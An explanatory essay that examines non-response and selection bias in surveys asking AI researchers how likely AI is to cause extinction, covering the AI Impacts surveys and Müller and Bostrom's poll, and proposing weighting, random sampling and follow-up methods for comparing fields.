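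Others have objected to the organisers' connections. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses the survey alongside effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Researchers who sympathise with that cause may be keener to take part if they associate the organisers with it.

Katja Grace, who has led the surveys, responds in an AI Impacts FAQ that the invitation gave people little to react to, since it described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". It also included names, affiliations and links to earlier surveys, but when Grace varied the logos and affiliations in 2022, any differences in response rates looked like noise. Grace concedes that this was not a careful experiment.

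About 95 per cent of people who answered any question reached the end of the survey, and on average 96 per cent of those who saw a question answered it. Another 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing. If all of them would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5 per cent, the share of people giving at least 5 per cent would fall from 58 to about 49 per cent, and the median would fall to just under 5 per cent. That assumption is very pessimistic, because these people could have seen only the first three pages, and extinction is first mentioned on the third.

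About 15,000 people never opened the survey, which leaves a lot of room for bias. Grace's best evidence about them is indirect. Respondents who had thought little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median probability of extinction as the whole sample. They are unlikely to have spent a quarter of an hour on the survey out of interest in AI safety, so the median doesn't seem to be the result of enthusiasts for the subject responding more often.

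This is good evidence against the claim that worried people were more likely to respond. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that convinced sceptics stayed away, because a sceptic who has thought hard about AI risk and finds the topic silly is missing from both groups. Grace knows of a few people who refused because of their opinions. In 2024 the team asked non-respondents why they had declined, and two of the 12 who replied said they did not want to encourage the consequences they expected from such research. Grace thinks one in ten is probably too high an estimate of such refusals. Even if it were right, and all the refusers would have answered below 5 per cent, about 53 per cent of everyone invited would still give at least 5 per cent.

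The median is less vulnerable to non-response bias than other figures because so many people answer exactly 5 per cent. In the survey, 38 per cent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 per cent chance. If people with that view replied at a rate of 23 per cent and everyone else at 12 per cent, their true share among those invited would be 25 per cent, and the overall response rate would still be 15 per cent. Grace accepts that non-response bias is hard to eliminate, though the FAQ calls a substantial effect on the results implausible.

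The dispute is about the views of AI researchers as a whole. Comparing fields requires stronger evidence, because a bias that barely changes the overall figure can still create a false gap between two fields if it is stronger in one of them. The check on people who had thought little about the subject would also work well here. If two fields differ among all respondents but not among those with little prior interest, selection becomes a more likely explanation, although real differences in what the fields know could produce the same pattern.

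### Remedies for field comparisons

The most useful step would be to draw a random sample of each field from a known list, such as the members of a professional association or people who publish in its main journals, and send everyone the same neutral invitation with the same payment. This would prevent the problem in Field's survey, where different groups were recruited through different channels. A known list also provides the benchmarks that McClain and colleagues lacked, who left the answers unweighted because no definitive figures exist for the make-up of AI experts as a group.

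Weighting means counting some answers more heavily than others so that the sample matches the population. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, the two conference groups made up 36 per cent of the people invited but 68 per cent of those who replied, and they were more pessimistic than the other groups. Weighting each group by the number invited would lower the mean probability of an existential catastrophe from 18 to about 12 per cent. Saeri and colleagues suggest re-weighted sampling for future versions of their study. For a comparison of fields, the weights should make each field's respondents match that field's list in seniority, region and employer. But weighting can't correct the bias in the example of fields A and B, because the worried people there reply more often within every such category.

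Teams should also publish response rates by field, which would at least show whether a field hardly took part. The rates alone rarely settle whether a gap is real. The 914 people in field A who didn't reply could all be worried or all be unworried, so the true share of worried people in that field could be anywhere from 3 to 94 per cent. A reported gap of 15 points would hold under every possible assumption about non-respondents only if more than 87 per cent of each field replied.

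A more realistic approach is to follow up with a random subset of the non-respondents in each field. If the team persuaded 100 of the 914 non-respondents in field A to answer and 19 of them were worried, the estimate for the whole field would be (30 + 0.19 × 914) ÷ 1,000, or 20 per cent, and the false gap would disappear. Persuading them is hard, as Müller and Bostrom found when they pressed their own non-respondents.

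Paying people may raise response rates, but it is unclear by how much. In the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, lilly proposed inviting only about 4,000 randomly chosen people and paying them around 100 dollars each. According to the reply, the team had tried 100 dollars the year before and, if anything, fewer people had responded. The AI Impacts FAQ still lists paying some respondents much more than 50 dollars as a way to estimate nonresponse bias. A team comparing fields could vary the payment at random within each one. If higher payments brought in more economists and the share who were worried fell, while the share of worried computer scientists stayed the same, part of the original gap between the two fields would have come from differences in who chose to respond.
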